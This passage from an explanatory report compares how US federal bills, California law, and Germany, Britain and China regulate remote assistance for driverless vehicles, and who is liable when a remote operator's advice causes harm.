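The bill would not address the practice that worried senators most, Waymo's use of centres in the Philippines, because it excludes most robotaxis. An adviser to a truck travelling between Dallas and Houston would need a commercial licence, but an adviser to a taxi carrying passengers in Dallas could hold a Philippine one.

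The bill would also require each manufacturer to certify its own safety case, which must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Sidley notes that federal standards usually set specific performance requirements instead, and that the new approach raises the question of how regulators will judge a safety case. A safety case could include the accuracy of remote advice, but a manufacturer that claims its trucks are safe without advice would have little reason to measure that accuracy.

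The bill never reached a vote of the full House. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, Congress will probably extend the current highway law, which expires on 11 December, and leave the new one to the next Congress. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House committee, has said talks won't start from scratch. The remote assistance rules may therefore return in 2027, although transport reformers want the committee to abandon the whole bill.

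A separate proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would cover robotaxis. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* describes a January draft that would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national data repository. Companies would report certain crashes and, each quarter, the total miles driven in paid service. State and local agencies could use the repository but couldn't demand crash reports that it already covers. Outsiders could use the mileage to calculate reliable crash rates, which they now have to piece together from company announcements. FreightWaves mentions no requirement to count help requests.

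The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February and is still pending. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* attributes the vote to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee. Sidley says a subcommittee considered the bill, which is more consistent with a total of only 23 votes.

Fong's bill, by contrast, would bar the transport secretary from issuing any regulation that "unduly burdens" carriers that use driverless trucks or discriminates against such trucks. A carrier might argue that a duty to report help requests does both, since human truckers don't have to report their calls to a dispatcher. The government could reply that a driverless truck, unlike a human trucker, may stop in a traffic lane while it waits for an answer.

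Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reports that Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a federal bill to set standard procedures for companies whose vehicles encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures. San Francisco's leaders supported the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). National procedures would help firefighters who now have to remember how each company's vehicles work.

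### California, Germany, Britain and China

California regulates remote operators more closely than the federal government does. Nuro says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox trains its operators under section 227.38(f) of the department's rules. When Zoox wrote to the senator, that section required companies testing driverless cars to run a training programme for remote operators and certify that each operator had completed it and held the right class of licence.

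A state law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, added duties towards emergency services from July 2026. Companies must keep a dedicated telephone line for them, and each car must let a responder beside it talk to a remote human. When officials send a message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, but the law's time limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. In the San Francisco power cut, an instruction to leave would have done little to help a car already stuck in a junction awaiting an answer.

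The state can also act on outcomes without a rule about remote help, as its order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways shows.

Germany's technical supervisor must be a natural person, and can approve manoeuvres or switch the vehicle off. When a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. The 2022 ordinance implementing the law required the supervisor to be qualified as an engineer or state-certified technician, which is much stricter than any American company's requirement. That qualification helps a supervisor interpret a fault warning, but is little help in judging whether a school bus is loading. The separate ordinance on remote driving treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver.

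Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle that travels with nobody responsible on board to have a licensed operator, a company that must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act leaves most of the details, such as qualifications and staffing, to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle isn't driving itself if someone is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle can therefore count as driving itself if a remote worker only answers occasional questions, but not if the worker watches the video ready to brake.

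The British Act is also much stricter about disclosure. Licensed companies that give the government false safety information, or withhold information it requires, can commit a criminal offence, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If a regulator with these powers had asked question 1(c), "confidential" would not have been a sufficient answer. The information would go to the government, but not necessarily to the public.

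China's national guidelines of December 2023 let fully driverless taxis rely on remote safety operators if the city government agreed, and required one operator for every three vehicles. Regulators have reportedly loosened that ratio. A ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it requires the same staff for a fleet that needs help once a day as for one that needs it every ten minutes. A duty to answer, for example, 99% of requests within 30 seconds would let companies reduce staff as their software improved, and would still apply when requests surged.

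### Who is responsible for harmful advice

Suppose an operator tells the delivery van that the oncoming lane is clear, and the van injures a cyclist whom neither the operator nor the sensors detected. The cyclist's claim would be handled differently in each country.

| Place | Who compensates the cyclist first |
|---|---|
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, whether or not anyone was at fault; the keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor |
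| Britain, for an authorised vehicle driving itself | The insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was responsible |
| Shenzhen, China, under its 2022 rules | The vehicle's owner or manager, who can then claim against the manufacturer if there was a defect |
| United States | Whoever is liable under state law |

In the first three, the cyclist doesn't have to find out whether the operator or the software made the mistake. In the United States, the cyclist may have to, depending on the state and the claim. A negligence claim could depend on what the operator saw and how long they looked, and the company holds the records of both. Contractors can complicate a claim further, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work but often not for a contractor's. Waymo uses vendors to oversee its agents in the Philippines.

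Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate hearing in February, "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers," according to CBS News. On this view, it makes no difference to the cyclist whether the error arose in the van or in the control room. The highway bill would adopt much the same principle for driverless trucks. According to Sidley, the manufacturer would normally take on a human driver's duties for real-time operation and the dynamic driving task. The bill would leave strict liability and existing common law defences in place.

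The bill's wording fits remote advice well, because the ADS is still driving when it follows a suggestion. It is less clear how the wording applies to a breakdown. If a truck stops correctly on the shoulder and an operator fails to send a crew for three hours, that failure has little to do with real-time driving, and an injured motorist might have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Lawsuits can also bring out information that companies won't volunteer, since a court can order them to hand over video and logs. Arbitration usually can't do this in public. Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws* reports that Smith told the senators arbitration often heavily favours the developers and can take place in secret. A passenger who has accepted a company's terms of service may have to use arbitration, while the injured cyclist, who never agreed to any terms, could still go to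 court.
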